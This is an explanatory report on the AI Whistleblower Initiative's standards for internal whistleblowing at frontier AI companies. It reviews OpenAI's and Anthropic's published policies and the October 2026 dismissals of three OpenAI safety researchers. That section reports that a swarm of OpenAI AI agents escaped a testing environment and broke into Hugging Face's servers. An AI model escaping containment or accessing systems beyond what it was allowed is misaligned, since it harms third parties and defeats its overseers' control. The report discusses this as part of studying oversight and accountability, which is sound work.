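# The AI Whistleblower Initiative's standards for internal whistleblowing at frontier AI companies

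## What AIWI asks of AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit project that supports people who work on the most capable AI systems and want to report a danger they have seen. Since July 2025 it has also pressed these people's employers to publish their whistleblowing policies. The campaign covers six developers, which AIWI calls frontier AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. A whistleblowing policy sets out who may report a concern, what they may report and to whom, what happens next, and what protection they get. The channels, people and procedures that put the policy into practice make up the company's internal whistleblowing system.

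At minimum, AIWI wants AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, whatever their quality. It also has views on what a good policy contains, but no single AIWI document appears to set a minimum for that. The criteria are spread across the campaign page, AIWI's reviews of company policies and the outside standards it cites.

### The OpenAI dispute and the Right to Warn letter

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation. A month later he disclosed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and that refusing had put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* collects press estimates of the equity's value, which range from $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May the journalist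 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such agreements. The terms forbade them even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from it, except where the obligation was mutual.

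The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) followed on 4 June. Its thirteen signatories were current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They argued that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share what they know, which leaves staff "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

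They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by touching vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
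4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Saunders, one of the signatories, later explained what each principle should prevent in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. His example of a bad process is a hotline to one board member, who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet. A good process would send the concern to every director and to outside bodies at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest sees it.

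In the fourth principle, the signatories concede that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public. How much discretion a company may ask of its employees therefore depends on how good its channels are, and outsiders had no way to judge that in June 2024.

### The campaign and its three levels

AIWI began in Berlin in early 2024 with research that drew on more than 100 governance researchers and insiders, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. Late that year it launched Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions. Koch leads the project with Maximilian Nebl; AIWI describes both as former tech entrepreneurs. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a long-established German support organisation, hosts it. The project was first called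 OAISIS and had taken its present name by July 2025.

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched the campaign Publish Your Policies at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. More than 30 organisations and individual experts signed the call. The launch newsletter, AIWI's *AI Companies*, lists supporters who include Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center from the whistleblowing field, and the Future of Life Institute, Encode and The Midas Project from the AI field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, as did the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the letter's signatories without charge. In its press release, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), AIWI called publication "a minimum standard to help protect insiders and the public".

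The campaign page, also titled *AI Companies*, sorts companies by how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy, includes a general statement against retaliation and gives a contact address. AIWI considers this too little information for anyone to evaluate the policy.

Level 1 means that the full policy is public, in every version if it varies between countries. AIWI lists what readers should then find:

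- a statement from senior leadership that the policy is active and that following it is essential to the company's culture
- a statement that the policy creates individually enforceable rights, and for whom
- the people and the kinds of wrongdoing it covers, with the most relevant underlying policies public as well
- reporting channels and investigation procedures, including timelines, appeals and the departments responsible
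- guarantees of independence
- measures of protection and support
- an explanation of the right to go to the authorities or the public

Level 2 concerns results. A company publishes how many reports it received and resolved, what came of them, how many people complained of retaliation and what share of reporters have since left. AIWI would also like to see how satisfied reporters were, how often they appealed, and whether staff know, understand and trust the system. Level 2 also includes evidence of regular reviews, ideally from a recurring outside audit. Companies can find a ready-made set of measures in the monitoring tool that Transparency International offers in *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust*.

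At the launch, all six companies reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2. These ratings only measure openness. AIWI notes that a company could score well on Level 1 with a poor policy, or on Level 2 with figures that show unhappy whistleblowers and retaliation.

However, openness can't be fully separated from a policy's content. A company can hardly publish a statement that its policy creates enforceable rights unless the policy does create them. AIWI avoids this problem by treating the items on its lists as examples rather than requirements. OpenAI has the Level 1 mark even though AIWI's review questions whether the protection from retaliation in OpenAI's policy is legally binding.

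### Where the criteria for content come from

AIWI refers readers to three general standards for a fuller account of what a policy should contain. *Internal whistleblowing systems* (Terracol, 2022) sets out the best-practice principles of Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation. *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) is the guideline from ISO, the international standards body. The third standard is from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2022), which represents companies. All three are voluntary, and they differ on points that matter here.

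None of them mentions AI. For AI-specific standards, AIWI pointed in 2025 to a rubric by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, as an indication of its own views. A later edition of that rubric has 29 items in five groups. AIWI said it would publish a proper framework of its own in due time. In July 2026, according to its list of *Publications*, AIWI and the research group CARMA benchmarked a federal whistleblower bill against best practice, but that exercise concerned legislation. FLI and Transparency International both signed the campaign, so their agreement with AIWI is not independent confirmation.

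| Group | What FLI looks for |
|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | Broad range of protected persons; policy easy for all of them to find; information on external reporting and the right to use it independently; written, oral and in-person channels; anonymous two-way contact; a channel run by an outside provider; a separate channel for reports about executives or directors; broad but clear scope |
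| Protection | Confidentiality; cover for responsible disclosure to the media as a last resort or in imminent danger; a list of prohibited reprisals; monitoring for at least 12 months after an investigation; exceptions to non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements; a good-faith standard; cover for those who handle reports |
| Investigation | Independent receiver, ideally attached to the board; acknowledgement within seven days; feedback within three months; independent investigators with AI expertise and resources; right of appeal |
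| Governance | Measures of effectiveness; rules for keeping and deleting data; secure case records; training; outside audit and certification |
| AI safety | Cover for reporting breaches of safety frameworks and commitments; for reporting to AI safety bodies; for reporting deception of evaluators, regulators or the public; for reporting poor risk management or security |

### Reportable concerns

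The Right to Warn signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A policy that invites only reports of lawbreaking has the same gap. The general standards mostly avoid it. ISO defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, even if the harm has not happened yet, and includes breaches of an organisation's own policies. Terracol uses a similar definition and adds that companies should not exclude reports because they involve trade secrets. This matters at AI companies, where nearly every technical detail is a trade secret. ICC describes a narrow definition (breaches of law, fraud, corruption) and a broad one, and lets each company define what it wants to receive.

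FLI explicitly calls for companies to protect staff who report breaches of a safety framework, suppressed safety results, or pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk. A safety framework is a company's published rules for managing severe risks from its models, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The safety framework needs its own mention because a company may be able to breach it without breaking the law. Suppose a company promises to finish certain tests before it releases a model, then releases the model without them. Unless a statute makes the promise binding, the company may have done nothing illegal, and an employee who reports the lapse would then not be covered by protections for reporting illegal conduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work at will, meaning that the company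 can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Such an employee has only the company's own policy to rely on, and can sue over a dismissal only if that policy grants a right that a court will enforce, rather than merely describing the company's intentions. This is why AIWI wants enforceable rights stated explicitly, and why Terracol asks organisations to tell staff which protections are required by law and which are voluntary.

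The gap has narrowed since AIWI launched its campaign. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the commitments in a developer's frontier AI framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. But a fine does not by itself protect the person who reported the violation, and promises made outside the framework, such as in an internal safety policy, may remain voluntary.

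### Anonymity and confidentiality

ISO distinguishes confidential reports, where the recipient knows the whistleblower's identity and shares it only with people who need to know, from anonymous reports, where even the recipient doesn't know it. Confidentiality fails when a handler reveals the whistleblower's identity, or when the handler is the person the employee fears. Anonymity guards against both but makes follow-up harder.

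Terracol wants companies to offer both confidentiality and anonymous reporting. Nobody beyond those competent to handle a report should learn the reporter's identity without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. If it does, the company should warn the reporter first. At least one channel should accept anonymous reports and let the handler write back, since an investigator who cannot ask questions may have to drop the case. FLI also requires two-way communication with anonymous reporters. The ICC guidelines require confidentiality but let each company decide whether to accept anonymous reports, so a company could follow them and still fall short of what the Right to Warn signatories ask for.

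AIWI's Level 1 list does not explicitly mention anonymity, but the campaign page elsewhere includes it among the features that distinguish a strong policy from a weak one. Terracol warns that, whatever the policy, the content of a report may reveal who wrote it if the organisation is very small or the whistleblower has talked with colleagues.

### Independence from management and the legal department

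Concerns about a rushed release are often about the people who decided to rush it. If a report goes to them, or to somebody whose career depends on them, the system may do little more than alert them to the critic. In its Level 1 list, AIWI asks for details of the guarantees of independence, and on its campaign page it asks whether executives or the board oversee the whistleblowing unit.

Terracol is the most specific about who should run the whistleblowing system. It says an impartial officer or office should do so, with enough money and authority, and report directly to both the board and the head of the organisation. In larger organisations, this person should preferably be neither an executive nor a director. There should also be a route for complaints about the officer. ICC is less strict. It says handlers should have "a large degree of autonomy" and report as high up as possible, and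 companies should consider independent oversight where they can. FLI adds a separate channel for reports about executives and directors, and investigators who understand AI safety. A human resources department may be independent of a research team but not understand what a failed evaluation means.

None of these standards explicitly bars the legal department from handling reports, but the rule against conflicts of interest is a reason to object to it. Company lawyers defend the company, and if the employee later sues or goes to a regulator, the team that took the report may have to defend the company against the same allegations. Transformer made this criticism of OpenAI, whose reporting channels ran through its legal team. In its review of OpenAI's policy, AIWI also pointed out that attorney-client privilege can keep the record of an investigation out of court, where the employee might need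 it.

### Protection from retaliation

OpenAI's threat to vested equity was unusually crude. AIWI's informants more often expect reprisals that are harder to prove. One insider wrote in AIWI's anonymous survey that using official channels "would likely result in subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A promise not to retaliate offers little protection on its own, because the company can always attribute a transfer or a poor review to something else.

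The standards define retaliation broadly. ICC lists dismissal and demotion but also ostracism, denial of training, blocked access to resources and withheld payment. ISO also counts a failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Terracol shifts the burden of proof. Once a whistleblower has shown a detriment, the person responsible for it must show clearly and convincingly that it was unrelated to the report. The company should punish anyone who retaliates and compensate the whistleblower for the loss, including lost future earnings. FLI's twelve months of monitoring address retaliation that comes after attention has faded.

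The other half of the problem is contracts, a concern that stems directly from the events of 2024. FLI wants companies to state explicitly that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Terracol proposes that the agreements themselves say the whistleblowing policy prevails in any conflict.

The standards differ on where people can report and still be protected. ICC says companies should always advise staff to report internally first, but must also tell them of their right to go to the authorities. Terracol protects people whether they report internally, to an authority or in public. AIWI asks companies to explain all of these routes.

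### Covered persons, including contractors

Contractors, suppliers' staff and other non-employees do much of the work around a frontier model. They can see the same dangers as employees, and a company can remove them by letting a contract lapse. A policy that covers only employees does not protect them. Former employees also need protection, because a company can still threaten their equity or references.

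ISO counts all of these as possible whistleblowers, along with investors, union representatives and people who have yet to join. Terracol extends protection to relatives and colleagues, people the company wrongly suspects of reporting, and those who refuse to take part in wrongdoing. FLI's minimum includes contractors, suppliers and shareholders. ICC's basic group is again narrower, covering only the company's own personnel and others who work under its direction. A company must consider whether it can protect outsiders before opening the channel to them.

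Terracol observes that the people allowed to use a hotline are not always the same people who are protected when they use it. In its Level 1 list, AIWI therefore asks who holds the enforceable rights. When Anthropic's policy appeared, AIWI said that one of the first points it needed to clarify was exactly how the policy covered research partners and the extended workforce.

### The case for publishing

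Like the letter, AIWI starts from the premise that many risks will be visible only to insiders. It argues that the public therefore has an interest in whether insiders can report them safely, and cannot judge that from a company's assurance that a policy exists. In AIWI's view, publishing a policy does a company little harm, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. Other companies already publish theirs, including ASML, Heineken, Tata Steel and ABN Amro. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

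Publishing whistleblowing policies would also help staff, who could read them without having to ask a manager. AIWI reports from its interviews that a large share of insiders do not know or understand their company's system, though it gives no figures, so the extent of the problem is unclear. One insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another said that managers were automatically told who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

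The claim that public feedback improves policies has less support. The research AIWI lists under that heading covers the benefits of good reporting systems and of cultures in which people speak up, but it is not evidence that publishing a policy produces either. Better evidence came later, after AIWI and a group of experts evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the findings to its leadership. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company expanded the policy in January 2026 and closed some of the gaps. This is only one case, and OpenAI had already been through a scandal.

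AIWI acknowledges that a published policy can still have a narrow scope or weak enforcement, and argues that openness is necessary but not sufficient. Regulators, journalists, researchers and job applicants can find the gaps in a public policy and press for changes, whereas restrictive terms in a secret policy may stay hidden for years.

I don't see how this solves the problem of a policy that reads well but fails in practice, and AIWI doesn't claim that it does. It names informal retaliation and under-resourced investigations as common ways such policies fail.

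Level 2 is AIWI's remedy, but without an outside audit, readers would have to rely on the company's own figures, which can be hard to interpret. If a company records two reports in a year, its employees may have had little to report or may have preferred to keep quiet. AIWI warns that a low number is not necessarily good news, so it also asks for surveys of whether employees know about the system and trust it.

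## OpenAI's policy and AIWI's review of it

In October 2024, five months after the dispute over its non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. The three-page Raising Concerns Policy covered officers, employees and "extended workers" (OpenAI, 2024). They could report concerns to a manager, HR, any member of the legal team, or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that also took anonymous reports.

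OpenAI then handled each concern according to how it classified it. It promised to investigate alleged misconduct, and some categories of report went directly to the board's Audit Committee. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including research plans and product launches, went to the team responsible for the subject. If an employee thought a planned launch was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule, the concern might therefore have gone back to the people planning the launch.

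### AIWI's evaluation of the 2024 policy

AIWI compared the policy with Transparency International's principles and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, which also binds OpenAI. It used data from FLI's AI Safety Index to check the text against what OpenAI reportedly did. The outside reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who convened the group that developed the ISO guideline, and Jennifer Gibson of Psst.org, which supports whistleblowers in the tech industry. An employment lawyer, a former Apple employee who had suffered retaliation and two members of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, AIWI's host, also took part. The panel knows the subject well, but most of its members support or represent whistleblowers, and none represents employers.

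AIWI found real strengths. The policy was public, offered several channels, covered contractors, threatened people who retaliate with discipline, and referred staff to federal authorities. But it also identified seven priority problems that would probably deter well-informed insiders from reporting safety concerns:

1. The legal team had too much control, although its first duty is to protect the company.
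2. Nothing showed that the board or another independent body was accountable for the system.
3. OpenAI published no measures of how well the system worked.
4. Whistleblowers could not count on any feedback, which OpenAI gave "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis".
5. The protections might not be enforceable, because standard at-will terms probably override them.
6. Staff could not tell which concerns would lead to an independent investigation, or who should receive them.
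7. OpenAI did not explain who could learn a whistleblower's identity.

AIWI warned readers not to conclude that OpenAI's system was worse than its competitors'. It thought companies with unpublished policies were unlikely to have stronger ones. That is plausible, since a company with a good policy has a reason to publish it, but nobody outside those companies could verify this.

### The revision of January 2026

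On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. Two weeks later, in a preliminary assessment, AIWI called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI found that 8 of its 13 recommendations had been at least partly met, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The three critical improvements were a central role for the Compliance team, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and time limits. AIWI said the first two only partly addressed its criticism.

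It is unclear how much of this AIWI caused. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the evaluation arrived. California's SB 53 had also just come into force, and the new policy names it. AIWI promised a fuller review "soon" but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so its scores are still based on a first reading.

### Two procedures for two kinds of concern

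In the new policy, OpenAI (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a law. The examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and weak monitoring. This definition meets AIWI's first criterion, the range of reportable concerns, much better than the 2024 text did.

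However, an AI safety concern does not get the same treatment as a report of misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, often with HR | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, on sufficient information |
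| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days | No time limit stated |
| News of progress | An update within 30 days of the report | Notice when the review has ended, with no time limit |
| Possible results | Discipline; better policies and processes | Compliance accepts that the decision involved the right people, or passes the issue to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
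| Later check on the whistleblower | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for certain concerns such as retaliation and harassment | None stated |

OpenAI states that its review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation. The review's stated goal is to help the company make the best safety decisions by giving staff more ways to contribute. Such a review suits a question such as whether a model's safeguards are strong enough, but it is a poor fit for a factual question, such as whether a team ran a test.

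AIWI welcomed the time limits as an answer to its complaint about silence after a report. But OpenAI sets them out only for reports of misconduct, so they may not help the people AIWI is mainly concerned with. Even for those reports, the two-business-day limit is a target, and "extenuating circumstances" can delay the 30-day update.

The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. In 2024 OpenAI listed any violation of its AI safety policies, along with fraud and harassment, as something to report. The equivalent entry in 2026 covers violations of law and *intentional* violations of company policy, although the general definition of misconduct still includes any conduct that violates OpenAI policy. A person who notices that a test result is missing usually can't tell whether somebody left it out on purpose.

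### Who receives a report, and who learns the name

Compliance now manages the Integrity Line, tracks every concern and coordinates the review. An anonymous reporter can exchange messages with the team through the line, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would reveal the person's identity. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) says the line has existed since April 2024, before the Right to Warn letter asked for anonymous channels. The letter's signatories wanted concerns to reach the board and outside bodies, but the line sends them to Compliance.

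Compliance is a better recipient than the legal team, but OpenAI does not state whom Compliance reports to, so AIWI could not tell how independent it is of Legal, HR and the executives. Lawyers still receive misconduct reports and sometimes investigate them. Investigators take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. AIWI found no right of appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, both of which are criteria in FLI's rubric. Compliance decides whether to send an AI safety concern to the board's committee, and the whistleblower cannot require it to do so.

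For staff in the EU, OpenAI promises not to reveal a whistleblower's identity beyond authorised personnel without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises to share names only with a small number of people who need to know. The 2026 policy omits the 2024 policy's ban on OpenAI personnel trying to find out who had made an anonymous report.

### Retaliation and covered persons

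OpenAI's new definition of retaliation covers demotion and reduced responsibilities. It also covers subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone, which addresses the quiet reprisals that AIWI's informants expect. The definition protects people who help a colleague report, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct.

The definition also has an exception for "honest feedback or performance management". Companies need an exception like this, since filing a report should not shield poor work from criticism. But this one could cover a disguised reprisal, and the policy does not follow Terracol's recommendation to place the burden of proof on the company. FLI wants companies to watch for reprisals for at least twelve months, far longer than OpenAI's single optional check covers. AIWI's objection about enforceability also stands, because OpenAI neither makes the promise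 binding nor tells staff that parts of it may be voluntary.

The policy covers employees, interns, agents, the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". Former employees and job applicants appear only in the EU appendix, where European law requires their protection. In the main text, OpenAI forbids retaliation against "anyone" who raises a concern in good faith, which could include a former employee, but it defines retaliation as adverse action against "you", and "you" as its current personnel. OpenAI writes in its January statement that confidentiality agreements still forbid former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

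Contractors count as covered persons, but in a footnote OpenAI asks members of the extended workforce to go to their own employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate".

### An example: the missing test

Suppose a staffing firm assigns a tester to OpenAI. After a model's release, the tester comes to believe that nobody ran a test the Preparedness Framework requires.

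OpenAI's policy covers the tester, and OpenAI's first example of an AI safety concern is noncompliance with the framework. It is less clear where the tester should report. If OpenAI employees decided to release the model without the test, the concern involves them, and the tester can report directly to OpenAI. If the staffing firm was supposed to run the test, the footnote may direct the tester to that same firm, which would decide what to pass on. But the footnote is attached to the passage on misconduct, so it may not apply to AI safety concerns. A cautious tester would have to work this out alone or ask somebody, and asking could reveal the concern.

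If the tester goes to OpenAI, they could speak to the team or to an OpenAI contact, since the company prefers people to raise safety concerns through normal business channels. The tester could also go directly to Compliance or report anonymously through the Integrity Line, though anonymity would do little to hide their identity if only four people knew about the test.

Compliance then consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If it learns that senior managers discussed the missing test and released the model anyway, it could conclude that the decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement" and end the review. But the same facts suggest an intentional violation of a safety policy, which OpenAI classes as misconduct and would normally investigate. The missing test may also breach SB 53. OpenAI does not explain which procedure takes priority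 when a report fits both. It would help the tester to describe the problem as a possible violation of law and policy and ask for a misconduct investigation, but the policy does not include this advice.

If the report stays on the safety side, the tester eventually hears that the review has ended. There is no deadline and no appeal, and OpenAI warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction.

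At any point, even before reporting internally, the tester may contact the California Attorney General without telling OpenAI. If OpenAI then ends the assignment, the tester can complain of retaliation. That complaint would count as a report of misconduct, so it would get the investigation and time limits that the original safety concern lacked. The tester's position is weaker if the staffing firm retaliates. OpenAI notes that the rules of a contractor's employer may apply instead of, or in addition to, its own.

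### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Around 1 October it dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

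OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that each had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI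 Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI has not made its evidence public.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that they never believed they had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his work. Balesni was seeking agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI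 had given her access for recruiting, IT failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

AIWI's founder, Koch, sided with the researchers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The argument relies on the same public statements as everyone else's, and those statements do not establish what the three researchers shared.

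The policy would protect the researchers only in some versions of these events. OpenAI promises that staff may report to "outside authorities", meaning regulators, law enforcement, legislatures and other government bodies. METR and Redwood do not qualify because they are private organisations. OpenAI also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct that colleagues should report. If OpenAI's account is correct, the policy did not protect the three researchers for what they sent outside the company.

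If the researchers are right, their contacts with evaluators were authorised work. The dismissals would then be retaliation if OpenAI was punishing them for raising safety concerns. The policy could apply even if they never filed a formal report, since OpenAI treats everyday discussion as the normal way to raise such concerns. But OpenAI itself would investigate a complaint of retaliation, and the policy offers no appeal.

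The published accounts don't show that any of the three used the Integrity Line or took a safety concern to Compliance before the dismissals. Their letter describes contacts with managers, executives and board members. They wrote it after losing their jobs and addressed it to recipients including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, two of the bodies to which Compliance can escalate a concern.

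The same is true of two employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They sent their warnings by email, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new safeguards followed. The passage does not mention the Integrity Line. Weak monitoring is one of OpenAI's own examples of an AI safety concern, and email to the people in charge is the kind of ordinary channel it recommends. A report to Compliance might have produced a record and a second opinion, or it might have ended with a finding that the right people had already decided.

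Even before late 2022, OpenAI employees had also complained to senior leaders and the board that security was too loose and that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). In October 2026 the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI therefore had good reason to enforce its rules on information, but staff also needed to know how those rules applied to evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the January policy does not cover what employees may tell them. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to make this clear.

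On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. OpenAI's policy promises protection to employees who report a safety problem in good faith to certain outside authorities, including Congress. The promise would therefore cover a report to Casar's office but not the same report to METR.

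## Anthropic's partial policy and the companies that publish none

In December 2025, fourteen months after OpenAI, Anthropic became the second frontier AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. The policy covers only breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other misconduct, including most violations of law, fell under separate policies that Anthropic had not published.

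Anthropic does not appear to have published those policies since. On its transparency page, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes three ways for employees to raise AI safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the RSP. It calls only the third anonymous. Outsiders can't tell whether employees have an anonymous way to raise other concerns.

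### Reportable concerns: breaches of the RSP

The policy's focus on the RSP makes sense because Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The published policy therefore covers reports on the commitments that the law is least likely to enforce.

However, the two frameworks don't cover the same risks. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The RSP's thresholds, as Anthropic described them in July 2026, concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. An employee who thinks colleagues skipped a required test of a model's hacking abilities may have no breach of the RSP to report, and would then need to use one of the unpublished policies, even though the compliance framework is the legally binding one.

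What counts as a breach also changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP. It replaced the whole text in February 2026 and had issued four further versions by July. The latest of these, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of safety goals and rules for the company's risk reports. Leaving a required section out of a risk report would presumably be a breach, but missing a roadmap goal might not be. Anthropic could hardly breach the industry recommendations, since they are only advice.

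Past lapses give an idea of what staff might report. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of the RSP during the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It had also replaced one set of test tasks, and the RSP was ambiguous about whether that required a change to the policy. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It also loosened the evaluation schedule, lengthening the interval from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush.

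### Anonymity and independence

Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company that runs reporting hotlines, and Anthropic says it cannot find out who filed an anonymous report. OpenAI gives roughly the same assurance about its Integrity Line.

By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, held that role when the company published the policy. Staff can approach other senior leaders instead, and under the December text, complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president.

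This arrangement has an advantage over a compliance or HR department, because the officer knows the RSP and understands what a missing evaluation means. But it is weak on independence, because the officer is in charge of the RSP, and a report that Anthropic has failed to follow it may well be about the officer's own work. The alternatives are also senior leaders, who may have taken part in the same decision, so none of them is the impartial officer that Terracol recommends.

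Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates, while at OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's committee. Regular updates make it harder for managers to withhold a series of complaints from the board. However, a report filed just after one update could wait almost three months for the next, and Anthropic may have released the model it concerns by then.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to receive regular briefings and request outside reviews of risk reports. The trustees would be natural recipients for complaints about senior executives, but Anthropic's summary of the change does not mention complaints from staff.

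### Retaliation and covered persons

Anthropic says it considers raising concerns internally about RSP noncompliance to be legally protected from retaliation. If that position holds up in court, it goes further than OpenAI's promise. AIWI said the statement could rest on various legal bases and that it would ask Anthropic which one it meant. The protection depends on that basis, because a company can't make a report legally protected just by saying so.

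In a winter 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy specified penalties for retaliation and a procedure for investigating complaints of it. The company did not tick the box for specific remedies, such as reinstatement or the compensation that Terracol recommends.

Anthropic encourages contractors to report, but words its promises for employees. AIWI noted the same problem in the December text, which Anthropic wrote "specifically" for employees and board members, although the people allowed to use the channel seemed to include research partners and evaluation organisations. Terracol warns about this gap between who may report and who is covered by the promises.

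### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic changed the policy two months after publishing it. According to Anthropic, the new version adds reporting channels, matches the rewritten RSP and lets employees ask informally about possible violations. The last change is useful because many lapses are ambiguous, as those of the first year were. Someone unsure whether a late evaluation counts as a breach can now ask before making an accusation, though asking may still draw attention to them. Anthropic describes this option as one for employees, so contractors may not have it.

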